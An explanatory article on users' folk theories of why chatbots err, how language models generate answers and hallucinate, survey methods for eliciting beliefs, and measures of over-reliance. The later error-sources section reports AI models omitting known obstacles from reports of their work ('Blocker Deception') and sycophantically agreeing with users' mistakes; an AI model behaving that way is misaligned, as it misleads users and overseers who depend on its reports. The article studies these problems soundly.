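# Folk theories of why chatbots err, and how they affect over-reliance

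## What folk theories are and why chatbots get things wrong

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how something works, often only partly put into words, that guides how a person deals with it. People hold folk theories about moving objects, household machines and, more recently, chatbots, which are programs that answer in ordinary language using a large language model, a statistical model of text. Some users believe that a chatbot looks up its answers, as a search engine does. Others believe that it only predicts words, that it is an authority whose answers settle questions, or that it thinks much as a person does. Chatbots make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, so users have to decide which answers to check and how. That decision depends partly on where they think mistakes come from.

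In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer-engineering students about the chatbot errors they had encountered. One student had asked a chatbot for the sources behind an answer and received references that did not exist. A chatbot that has not searched the web generates its list of sources by the same process as the answer, so it can invent both. Many students in the survey instead pictured a chatbot as a research engine that makes something up when its "database" has no answer. Asking for sources would be a sensible way to check a database, because a stored record came from somewhere. This student noticed that the references were fake, but a student who accepted a plausible list would not have checked whether the works existed and supported the answer. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not match each student's beliefs with that student's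 habits, so we don't know how often picturing a chatbot as a database leads students to check its answers by asking it for sources.

The meaning of "folk" has shifted a little. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used it for theories that a social group shares and that people pick up from everyday experience or from one another, and contrasted them with theories that specialists learn from scientific literature. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses it for a way of explaining, regardless of who does it, so a researcher can hold both a technical account and a folk theory of the same system. Lin's sense suits chatbots better, since journalists, critics and researchers all repeat slogans about them.

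A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which they use to predict what it will do. A folk theory is the part of that model that explains why the system behaves as it does. For example, someone's mental model may include the expectation that a chatbot will get recent news wrong, and their folk theory may be that it learned everything from old web pages. Functional understanding means knowing how to use a system, and structural understanding means also knowing how it works inside. A user who has learned that a chatbot answers better with the document pasted in has functional understanding, and can use the chatbot well without knowing why pasting helps.

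Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Researchers calculate both from trials in which they already know the right answers. A warning that makes people distrust everything will lower over-reliance but raise under-reliance, so teachers and designers usually want to improve discrimination, which is how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they accept answers in general. Checking means testing an answer against something other than its own wording, such as a document, a calculation or a second source. Asking the chatbot how confident it is, as some of the students did, doesn't count as checking.

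### Two theories of the thermostat

A wrong theory does not always lead to wrong actions. Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about heating their homes and found two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls the flow of water. The valve theory is wrong about how the furnace works, because this kind of furnace runs at one constant rate. One interviewee, Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a gas pedal and said that in a cold house he might turn it up high to get heat quickly, then turn it down later. Of the twelve people Kempton interviewed most closely, two held the full valve theory and at least three held part of it. From these interviews and two small surveys, Kempton estimated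 that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory. The estimate is rough because nobody had surveyed a national sample.

The valve theory often leads people to good decisions. Someone who holds it expects a higher setting to burn more fuel, so they turn the heat down at night. This does save energy, but the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat to the outside. Another informant's husband reasoned from the feedback theory, which describes the thermostat more accurately, but he didn't account for heat loss. He wrongly argued that warming the house back up from 55 degrees would take more fuel than holding it at 65 all night.

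The valve theory also has drawbacks. It encourages people to keep adjusting the dial, and someone who turns it up high and forgets to turn it back down wastes fuel. In records from New Jersey town houses, Kempton found one household that changed the setting nearly every waking hour. This fits a valve theory, but Kempton had not interviewed the residents and acknowledged that a quarrel about the temperature could also explain it.

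Folk theories also last. While answering Kempton's questions, Bill worked out part of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had since forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old ways. A theory can also affect behaviour only when people have a reason to act on it. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, a later study of smart radiator valves in 47 flats, drew on a year of records and classed 24.5% of households as making little or no use of the controls. Those residents' beliefs about heating can hardly have affected how they set the valves. Similarly, a chatbot user's theory of why chatbots err can hardly affect which answers they check if they never check any.

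Engineers prefer the feedback theory because they can build a full account on it by adding details. Users want something else from a theory, and Kempton concluded that a theory that helps people design thermostats is "not guaranteed to be a good theory for using them". By the same reasoning, we can judge a belief about chatbots by whether it leads people to check the answers that need checking, and to check them in the right way. To do that, we need to know how a chatbot produces an answer and where the process fails.

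### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the last day to register to vote in their county. The process that produces the answer starts with pretraining, long before the question. The developer gathers a very large collection of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the collection, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. The lower the probability the model assigns to the real text, the larger this penalty is.

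According to Lin, training produces an approximation of how language continues in a given context, not a table of ready-made answers. For the voter's question, the weights hold a compressed blend of many pages about registration from different states and years.

The developer then trains the model further. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's responses, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers also use another AI model's judgements in place of people's. Lin stresses that this further training changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so nobody can remove it like a filter. Lin therefore distinguishes pretraining from the deployed system, the first of four distinctions. A description of pretraining, such as "just autocomplete", leaves out everything that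 comes after it.

The product places the voter's question in the context window, the text that the model can process at once, along with the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any files the user has attached. The window can be large. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a window of 1.05 million tokens.

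Lin also distinguishes three kinds of memory that users easily confuse. Parametric memory is stored in the model's weights, as a lossy compression of the training text that stays fixed during ordinary use. Contextual memory is the text currently in the context window. External memory is information the product stores outside the model, such as user profiles, logs and document stores, and inserts into the window when needed. In the voter's case, an old deadline may come from the weights and the county's name from the conversation, but the current deadline has to come from a page that the product fetches.

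Chatbots use tools to fetch information. Instead of an answer, the model can output a command, such as a search query. The product runs the search, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again, and it may repeat this many times before the user sees anything. Tools can make a large difference to results. Lin cites an early experiment in which GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

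At each step the model outputs only probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule picks one token. The rule may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw at random in a way that favours probable ones. This is the basis of Lin's distinction between the distribution a model has learned and the particular sample a user sees. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. A user who asked only once would have seen one confidently stated date and no sign that the answers varied.

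One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students concluded that if the answer changes each time, the model is probably guessing. Research supports this rule, since several methods for detecting fabrication compare a model's answers to related questions. But an answer that stays the same may still be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time and never the correct 1.

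Lin's last distinction is between competence at tasks and agency. In Lin's view, a model can perform a task well without the beliefs, intentions or human-like understanding a person would bring to it. When a user asks a chatbot why it made a mistake, the reply is another sample from the model and may not be a first-hand report of what went wrong.

### Where the errors come from

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is false content presented as fact, such as an invented citation. Kalai and colleagues (three of the four work at OpenAI) trace it partly to pretraining and partly to how developers score their models.

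Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing: sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a pile of statements, half of them drawn from the training text and half of them random errors. Sort them by the probability that the model assigns to each, counting those above a certain threshold as valid. The share that lands on the wrong side is the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that for a pretrained model

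error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold, that is, how far the probability it gives to the statements above the threshold departs from their true share. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays the middle term is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

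The remaining factor is how well the model can sort correct answers from incorrect ones. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and seldom misspells. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model whose training text never mentioned it can sort the candidate dates no better than chance. Its misclassification rate then approaches one half, and the lower bound on its error rate approaches one.

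A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model should be fairly reliable on facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday, but not on a date that appears in a single obituary. Users can therefore expect fabrications to cluster in specific, rarely mentioned details. The proof assumes error-free training text, so the errors and half-truths in real text should raise the error rate. It doesn't depend on the model producing one word at a time.

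The theorem is too narrow to be read as a general law about truth. It grew out of an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as a statement that belongs to a given body of documents. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that under this definition a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were true. The 2025 proof works with valid and invalid statements, but it still concerns models fresh from pretraining, which users do not talk to.

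Kalai and colleagues also reject the common claim that fabrication is inevitable. A program with a small question-and-answer database and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate. They argue that test scoring explains why further training has not brought chatbots closer to this. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so any guess that might be right earns more on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit.

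They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering with less than a 90% chance of being right lowers the expected score. This argument about incentives is weaker than their proof about pretraining, because it shows what the tests reward but not how much of the fabrication in a given product comes from optimizing for test scores.

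Some errors occur even when a model has all the facts it needs. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK although the word was in the prompt. The model received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which make individual letters hard to identify. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A user who suspected a gap in the model's knowledge might have searched the web, when counting by hand would have settled the question.

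Search makes some errors rarer and introduces others. A product that answers from its weights alone can give the voter last election's deadline. A product that searches can find an outdated page or misstate the right one. One student in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey asked for a summary of a scientific paper and got statistics and references that the paper did not contain. Another asked for a journal paper and got a PDF that students had shared. In such cases the source exists and its link works, so a user who checks only the link will miss the error. To catch it, the user has to open the source, check its type and age, and find the claim in it.

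Chatbots also agree with their users' mistakes, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. A student said that a chatbot given a worked solution would solve the problem the same way, even when the solution was wrong, because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". This is a folk theory that credits the chatbot with motives. The account above suggests instead that the user's mistake, once in the context window, makes a matching answer more probable. Training on people's preferences may add to the effect if people prefer to hear that they are right. A user who shows a chatbot their own answer and asks whether it is correct therefore makes agreement more likely, so that agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

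The last kind of error matters more as chatbots take on whole tasks. A chatbot may hit an obstacle, work around it or give up, and then present the result without saying so. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra for users' hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. A user who hands over a whole project depends on the chatbot's own report of how it went.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), lists as a main finding that both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers did not intend. The reporting problem predates this release, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System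 Card* (September 2026) already included a test built around a broken search tool.

An omission of this kind is hard to catch by reading the output. If a user asks for a summary of five reports and the chatbot can open only four, every sentence of the summary may be true of those four, so fact-checking each sentence would find no errors. The user has to check whether the chatbot used all five reports, by looking at the list of files it opened or at the fifth report itself.

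### How often chatbots are wrong

The same model can make more or fewer errors depending on the product built around it. Lin cites a test called FreshQA, on which the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rose by between 32.6% and 49.0% when researchers added retrieved text to the questions. PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads whole scientific papers, still got some answers wrong, although its precision on questions about the scientific literature was 85.2%, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts with full internet access.

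Lin concludes that evaluations should test the deployed system. Two people who say they asked the same chatbot may have used systems with different instructions, tools and safeguards, so an error rate measured on one set-up may not hold for the other.

Whether a chatbot errs depends as much on the question as on the product. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, although large models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong. Voting rules change between elections and vary from place to place, so chatbots are prone to giving outdated answers and making up details about them. A chatbot's correct answers about familiar history are therefore weak evidence that it will get a county's voter registration deadline right.

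General measures of factual error are harder to interpret. Developers who tried GPT-6.2 in its first hours complained of a higher rate of hallucination, according to 极客公园, but early complaints can at best suggest whether the rate rose or fell, not by how much. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite an analysis of three million reviews of mobile apps, in which hallucinations made up 1.75% of the reports of AI errors. Because this is a share of complaints, it doesn't show how many answers were wrong.

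OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra measures hallucination using cases that users had flagged. Testing on conversations where errors are likely helps a developer compare one model with the next. But because users flag problems they notice, the sample is unlikely to include fabrications that they believed.

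## Finding out what users believe

When a user flags a wrong answer, the developer learns that the user noticed an error, but not what the user thinks caused it. To find that out, someone has to ask the user or infer it from what the user does. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a research workshop proposal, sorts the methods into four families. In interviews and open-ended questionnaires, participants explain their thinking in response to the researcher's questions. In think-aloud and teach-back studies, participants lead, either by talking while they use a system or by explaining it as if to a learner. Researchers can also score people's judgements, such as predictions of what a system will do, or analyse things people make, such as drawings.

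Each method rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is. Interviewers assume that people can put their mental models into words, while researchers who test predictions assume that people's expectations reveal them. Sanchez, who had reviewed 88 empirical studies of people's mental models of AI, warns with the other organisers that these differences make results hard to compare. The share of people who believe that chatbots look answers up is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question they were asked.

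### Open questions and focus groups

An open question lets people bring up causes that the researcher had not thought of. In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil asked their 63 computer-engineering students three open questions in an online course questionnaire. They asked for examples of hallucination, then how the students identified it, and finally "Do you know why LLMs [large language models] hallucinate? Discuss!" Fifty-two students gave an explanation, though nine of them said they were unsure. Of the other eleven, five wrote that they did not know.

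The first author gave each meaningful piece of text in the answers one or more short labels, called codes, such as "fabricated citations". The two authors then grouped the codes into themes. The second author reviewed the first author's codes and agreed with about 93% of those on causes. They would probably have agreed less often if they had coded the answers separately.

Shoufan and Esmaeil found four theories of why chatbots fabricate. Their search-engine model is the look-up theory, the belief that a chatbot retrieves stored answers. One student wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned". Their pattern-detection model is the autocomplete theory, the belief that a chatbot picks likely next words from patterns in text. Other students blamed errors on the chatbot's lack of understanding, which Shoufan and Esmaeil call the ungrounded cognition model.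 A smaller group blamed vague or incomplete prompts. Someone who holds this last theory may respond to a wrong answer by rewording the prompt, without checking the next answer any more carefully.

We can't tell how many of these future engineers described a database, because Shoufan and Esmaeil count comments instead of students and give no figure for each theory. They report that most students blamed the way chatbots generate text, and that over 40% of the comments in that group mentioned prediction or probability. So some students held the look-up theory even though most of the class gave an explanation closer to the textbook one.

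Some comments fit more than one theory. In twenty, students blamed the training data, and in half of those they blamed gaps in it. Shoufan and Esmaeil suggest that the search-engine model may explain why students so often mention gaps. But one student wrote that models short of data on a topic "try to fill in the gaps by guessing", which could also describe word prediction. The student was also partly right, since models fresh from pretraining do worst on facts that rarely appear in their training text. Students who mention a "database" don't necessarily hold the search-engine model either, as a few blamed fabrication on the *lack* of a database of verified facts.

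The students relied heavily on impressions to detect errors. Slightly more than half of the 96 usable comments described noticing that an answer seemed illogical, too long, too general or short of evidence. The other 46% described verifying the answer in some way. Of these, 70% (only about a third of all comments) involved something outside the chatbot, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code, and 30% involved going back to the same model.

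Students could also describe only the errors they had noticed. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about kinds of error concerned wrong or invented references. Shoufan and Esmaeil think this is because references are easy to verify, while flawed reasoning takes expertise to spot. A student's theory of why chatbots err may therefore be based on an unrepresentative set of errors.

Questionnaires record people's theories but seldom where those theories came from. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) analysed focus groups to study how laypeople build their theories. Participants interpreted terms such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own use of chatbots and made analogies with familiar objects. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what it is like and what they expected of it. Li and colleagues found that these theories shaped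 people's strategies for dealing with chatbots.

Teachers have reason to examine how people interpret technical terms. Someone who hears "machine learning" could reasonably conclude that a chatbot learns from each correction, although its weights stay fixed during ordinary use. A focus group can reveal such reasoning because participants have to explain themselves to one another. However, it is a poor way to measure how common a belief is, because participants can pick up one member's vivid comparison during the discussion and seem to have believed it beforehand.

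### Metaphors and drawings

People who can't explain how AI works can often compare it to something. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They asked them for "the best metaphor for how AI works", phrased as "AI is like …", and told them there were no wrong answers. Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 metaphors.

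The most common answers compared AI to a tool or a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Another 5% compared it to a library or encyclopedia, 3% to a teacher, 2% to a friend and 1% to a god. Over time, comparisons to search engines became less common, and those to teachers, friends, assistants and gods became more common. The data end in August 2024, so they are better evidence of how beliefs shifted in ChatGPT's early years than of what people believe now.

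Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor made AI sound. For a sentence such as "AI is a teacher", they used a language model to estimate how probable "he", "she" and "it" would be in place of "AI". The score is

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

and they counted a metaphor as human-like if its score was above zero. By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period. The method makes it practical to score thousands of answers, but it depends on wording. "Teacher" normally refers to a person, so the metaphor counts as human-like even if the participant only meant that AI supplies answers. One participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", which is nearer to the oracle theory than to the person theory.

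It helps to ask people to explain the metaphors they use for AI. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, a study of how school students see generative AI, one student compared it to a friend "because it is always there for us", and another to a helpful friend "because it gives friendly and accurate answers". Both would count as "friend", but only the second reason gives any indication of whether the student expects mistakes.

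Cheng and colleagues report that people's metaphors for AI, together with the human-likeness, warmth and competence those metaphors implied, predicted their trust in it, accounting for about a fifth of the variation between people (r² = 0.21). But the study measured trust with a questionnaire. It did not test whether someone who compares AI to a library checks fewer answers than someone who compares it to a child.

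Drawings are better suited to showing which parts people think a system has and what passes between them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through a hotel booking with ChatGPT, which used an extension from the travel company Expedia, and with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel plugin. The participants then drew where their data went while thinking aloud. They held four mental models, which differed in the chatbot's role. In one, the chatbot represented its parent company. The study was about privacy, but similar drawings could show whether users think an answer comes from the chatbot itself or from a website it has consulted.

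The participants in this study had no failed booking to explain. Responses had varied in pilot tests, so Wang and colleagues kept the sessions comparable by supplying the prompts, stopping each task before the final request and showing a screenshot of a successful confirmation. A researcher interested in errors could ask people to draw what they think happened when a chatbot booked the wrong hotel.

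### Surveys with fixed answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their published analysis focused on attitudes to AI. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post by the education researcher Punya Mishra, used their public data to examine what people thought chatbots were doing. One poll question asked what the AI is actually doing when it responds to a prompt.

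| Answer chosen | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| a human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Regular users answered much like everyone else, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word prediction. If regular users are the roughly 30% of respondents who used chatbots at least sometimes, their margin of error is nearly six points, so the survey can't detect small differences. Still, it gives no sign that regular use corrects the look-up theory. Frequent users did do better on a question about how AI learns to write. Of all respondents, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written down rules.

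The wording may have affected the results. "Guessing" sounds like a criticism, whereas an "exact answer" from a "database" sounds dependable, so some respondents may have answered according to how good or bad they thought chatbots were. The question also had no option for a chatbot that searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds, and a user who had watched a chatbot do this might well have picked the database as the nearest description. Since the four shares add up to 100%, respondents who had no idea seem to have had to pick an answer.

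Another question tested whether people knew the term "hallucination", and 51% answered correctly. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra takes the 51% as the share of the public who know that AI can make things up, but someone who had caught a chatbot inventing a reference and had never heard this called hallucination could easily have answered wrongly. A survey meant to find out whether people expect fabrication should describe it in ordinary words.

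### Reactions, predictions and behaviour

Researchers can also show people a particular output and ask what happened. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on reactions to nonsensical answers. People with a computing background or long experience of chatbots treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices tended to see it as the model acting on its own, and found it unsettling. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them when it gave flattering or authoritative replies. Participants' explanations also affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. Asking about a concrete case can bring out a person theory in someone who would never say that chatbots have intentions if asked a general question.

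Researchers can also ask users to predict what a system will do, then compare the prediction with what it does. This is especially useful for agentic chatbots, which carry out tasks across files, applications and websites. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out. If the belief is wrong, the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to another company. Asking "Will the agent be able to read this file?" would reveal the belief before it does any harm, even if the programmer has no general theory of how agents work.

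Researchers have begun to study what users know and want to know about agentic chatbots. Lin cites a 2025 study on this by Brachman and colleagues as evidence that users confuse generating an answer with searching for one. According to other work Lin cites, users also misunderstand what a chatbot's different kinds of memory store and reuse. An interviewer can test for both misunderstandings by asking participants to predict what a chatbot will do, for example whether it will be able to use details from their last conversation in a new one. The right answer depends on the product and its settings, so the interviewer needs to test the same set-up that the participant uses.

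Researchers can find evidence of users' beliefs in their behaviour, without asking questions. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, a 2021 paper on games, argued that records of how people play with or against an AI can help researchers understand players' mental models, in addition to what players say. The equivalent for chatbots would be a log of which links users open, which questions they repeat and which answers they copy. Such a log is often consistent with several beliefs. A user who opens a cited source may doubt that it exists, or may trust it completely and want to read more.

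### Coding one answer

Suppose a chatbot has invented a reference, and a user explains, "It didn't have the paper in its data, so it gave me the closest thing." (This answer is made up, but it resembles several from Shoufan and Esmaeil's students.) The fair code is "gap in data", with a note that the answer fits both the look-up and the autocomplete theory. "Data" could mean a store of documents that the chatbot searches or the text it learned from, and "the closest thing" could mean the nearest stored record or the most similar-sounding string of words. A hurried coder would see the word "data" and choose only the look-up theory. The answer doesn't support a person theory, because nothing in it suggests that the chatbot meant to deceive.

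The interviewer could then ask, "If the paper had been in its data, could it still have got the reference wrong?" A user with the look-up theory would probably say no, because the chatbot would have pulled up the right record. A user with the autocomplete theory would probably say yes, because the chatbot could still have put the wrong author or year with the title. The interviewer should also ask why, since a user with the look-up theory might say yes because someone had typed the record in wrongly. The question uses the user's own word, "data", rather than "database" or "predict", which would suggest an answer.

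The interviewer also needs to know whether the chatbot searched the web. If it did, and cited a real but unsuitable paper, "the closest thing" might accurately describe a search result. In this example the reference does not exist, so the interviewer could also ask where the user thinks its title came from.

### Mixed theories, slogans and supplied answers

Even a well-chosen follow-up question may reveal more than one theory per person. In the Searchlight survey, 39% of respondents said that AI learned to write by reading text, but only 28% said that it answers by predicting words. If everyone answered both questions, at least 11% believed that AI learned from text but gets its answers from a database, a script or a human writer. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants described AI as "if google pretended to be a human", which combines the look-up theory with some of the person theory.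 It is therefore safer to record every theory in an answer and to ask about more than one situation, because the same user may think of a chatbot as a reference book when asking for the date of an event and as a colleague when asking for advice.

People also repeat explanations they have picked up elsewhere. According to Lin, "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of large language models, including their scale, training data and the harms of human-like text. It became a folk theory when people detached it from that critique and used it as a general account of what the models are. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students introduced an explanation about patterns in training data with "upon doing some research, I found". The students answered under their own names for a university course, and could have looked up the answer or asked a chatbot for it. Their explanations show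 what they could report, which may differ from what they rely on when using a chatbot.

Shoufan and Esmaeil noticed a similar gap across the class. Students recognised that chatbots can be convincingly wrong, yet most of their comments on detecting errors described judging an answer by how it seemed. To find out whether a stated theory guides someone's actions, an interviewer can ask what they would do before using the next reference the chatbot gives them. This works better than asking whether they would check it, because most people know they are supposed to say yes.

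Finally, people may choose a theory from a list even if they would not have offered it themselves. When Cheng and colleagues asked for a metaphor for AI, about 14% of answers compared it to a search engine or a library. In the Searchlight survey, 45% chose the database from a list, and 28% chose word prediction. None of the 20 common metaphors in the earlier study was about predicting words, although one participant did describe "a computer predicting the next word". The supplied options can't account for the whole difference, because the metaphor study was earlier and asked about AI in general, and a metaphor need not describe a mechanism. A researcher could measure the effect by asking the same chatbot users an open question and then showing them the list. Those who mention a database only after seeing the list may hold the look-up theory loosely, or may have lacked the words for it before.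 Asking them to predict what the chatbot would do in a new case could help to tell which.

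## Measuring over-reliance and checking

A user's prediction of what a chatbot will do can reveal a belief, but not whether that belief affects which answers the user accepts. To find that out, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong answers and record what they accept. This gives two rates:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

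Discrimination combines the two rates. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose scoring people's checking with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well observers tell signals from noise. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that each answer gives the user an impression of how sound it is, and that the user accepts every answer whose impression passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong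 answers make, so a user who can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, also measures the threshold, using the criterion c. This is minus half the sum of the same two z values, so a negative c means that the user accepts answers readily.

Suppose that group A uses a chatbot without a warning and group B uses it after a warning about mistakes.

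| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 60% | 45% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 10% | 25% |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 0.67 − (−0.13) = 0.80 |
| c | −0.77 | −0.27 |

Over-reliance fell by 15 percentage points, but people got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Group B accepted 45% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones. If the warning had only made people more cautious, the group would still have accepted about 82% of right answers.

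If 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, group B accepts 1.5 fewer wrong answers than group A and rejects 13.5 more right ones. The warning is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could be true for questions about drug doses but is unlikely for film trivia.

The formula fails when someone accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds half an answer to the number accepted and one to the number shown, so three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. With so few answers, the correction largely determines the score, so researchers need many answers from each person or must pool people into groups.

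### Rates with different denominators

Studies often use the same terms for different calculations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI helpers, reports over-reliance of 1.7%, which is how often the AI misled teams that had started with the right answer. This figure excludes cases in which the team and the AI were both wrong, so it can't be compared with group A's 60%.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews with advice from an AI. When people first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which means that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a positive c, which means that they were reluctant to change their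 minds. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so this reluctance often kept them from a right answer. Chatbot users may be less reluctant, because they often have no answer of their own before they ask.

The choice of denominator can reverse a study's conclusion. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations that university students had with ChatGPT during quizzes in autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was new to many of them. Students got the question wrong after ignoring correct advice in 14.6% of conversations, and after following wrong advice in about 4%. The paper concluded that the students did not over-rely on AI. But ChatGPT was wrong in only 56 conversations, and students followed it in 30 of those, so over-reliance was 54% by the formula above. Students followed 62% of the answers that were correct and relevant, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2.

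These recalculated figures are rough. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, did most of the labelling, and it agreed with human experts on just over 85% of test labels. Students still got the quiz question right in 17 of the 30 conversations where they were labelled as following a wrong answer, so either some labels were mistaken or those students followed only part of the advice.

### When a check is worth its cost

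Checking takes time, so checking everything would be wasteful. A check is worth making when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 10% of a chatbot's references are wrong, that opening the source would expose nine in ten of those, and that fixing a wrong reference in a finished report would take an hour. Opening a source then saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 = 5.4 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. Checking only that the link works might expose three in ten wrong references, which would save 1.8 minutes on average.

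To choose between the two checks, the user should compare the extra time with the extra benefit. Opening the source exposes a further six in ten wrong references, which is worth 3.6 minutes. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule for chains of AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to people. It also multiplies the benefit by the chance that the next step will not go wrong by itself, because checking an input achieves little if the work done with it will fail anyway. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, students followed a right and relevant ChatGPT answer 131 times but still got the quiz question wrong in 66 of those cases, which checking the answer could not have prevented.

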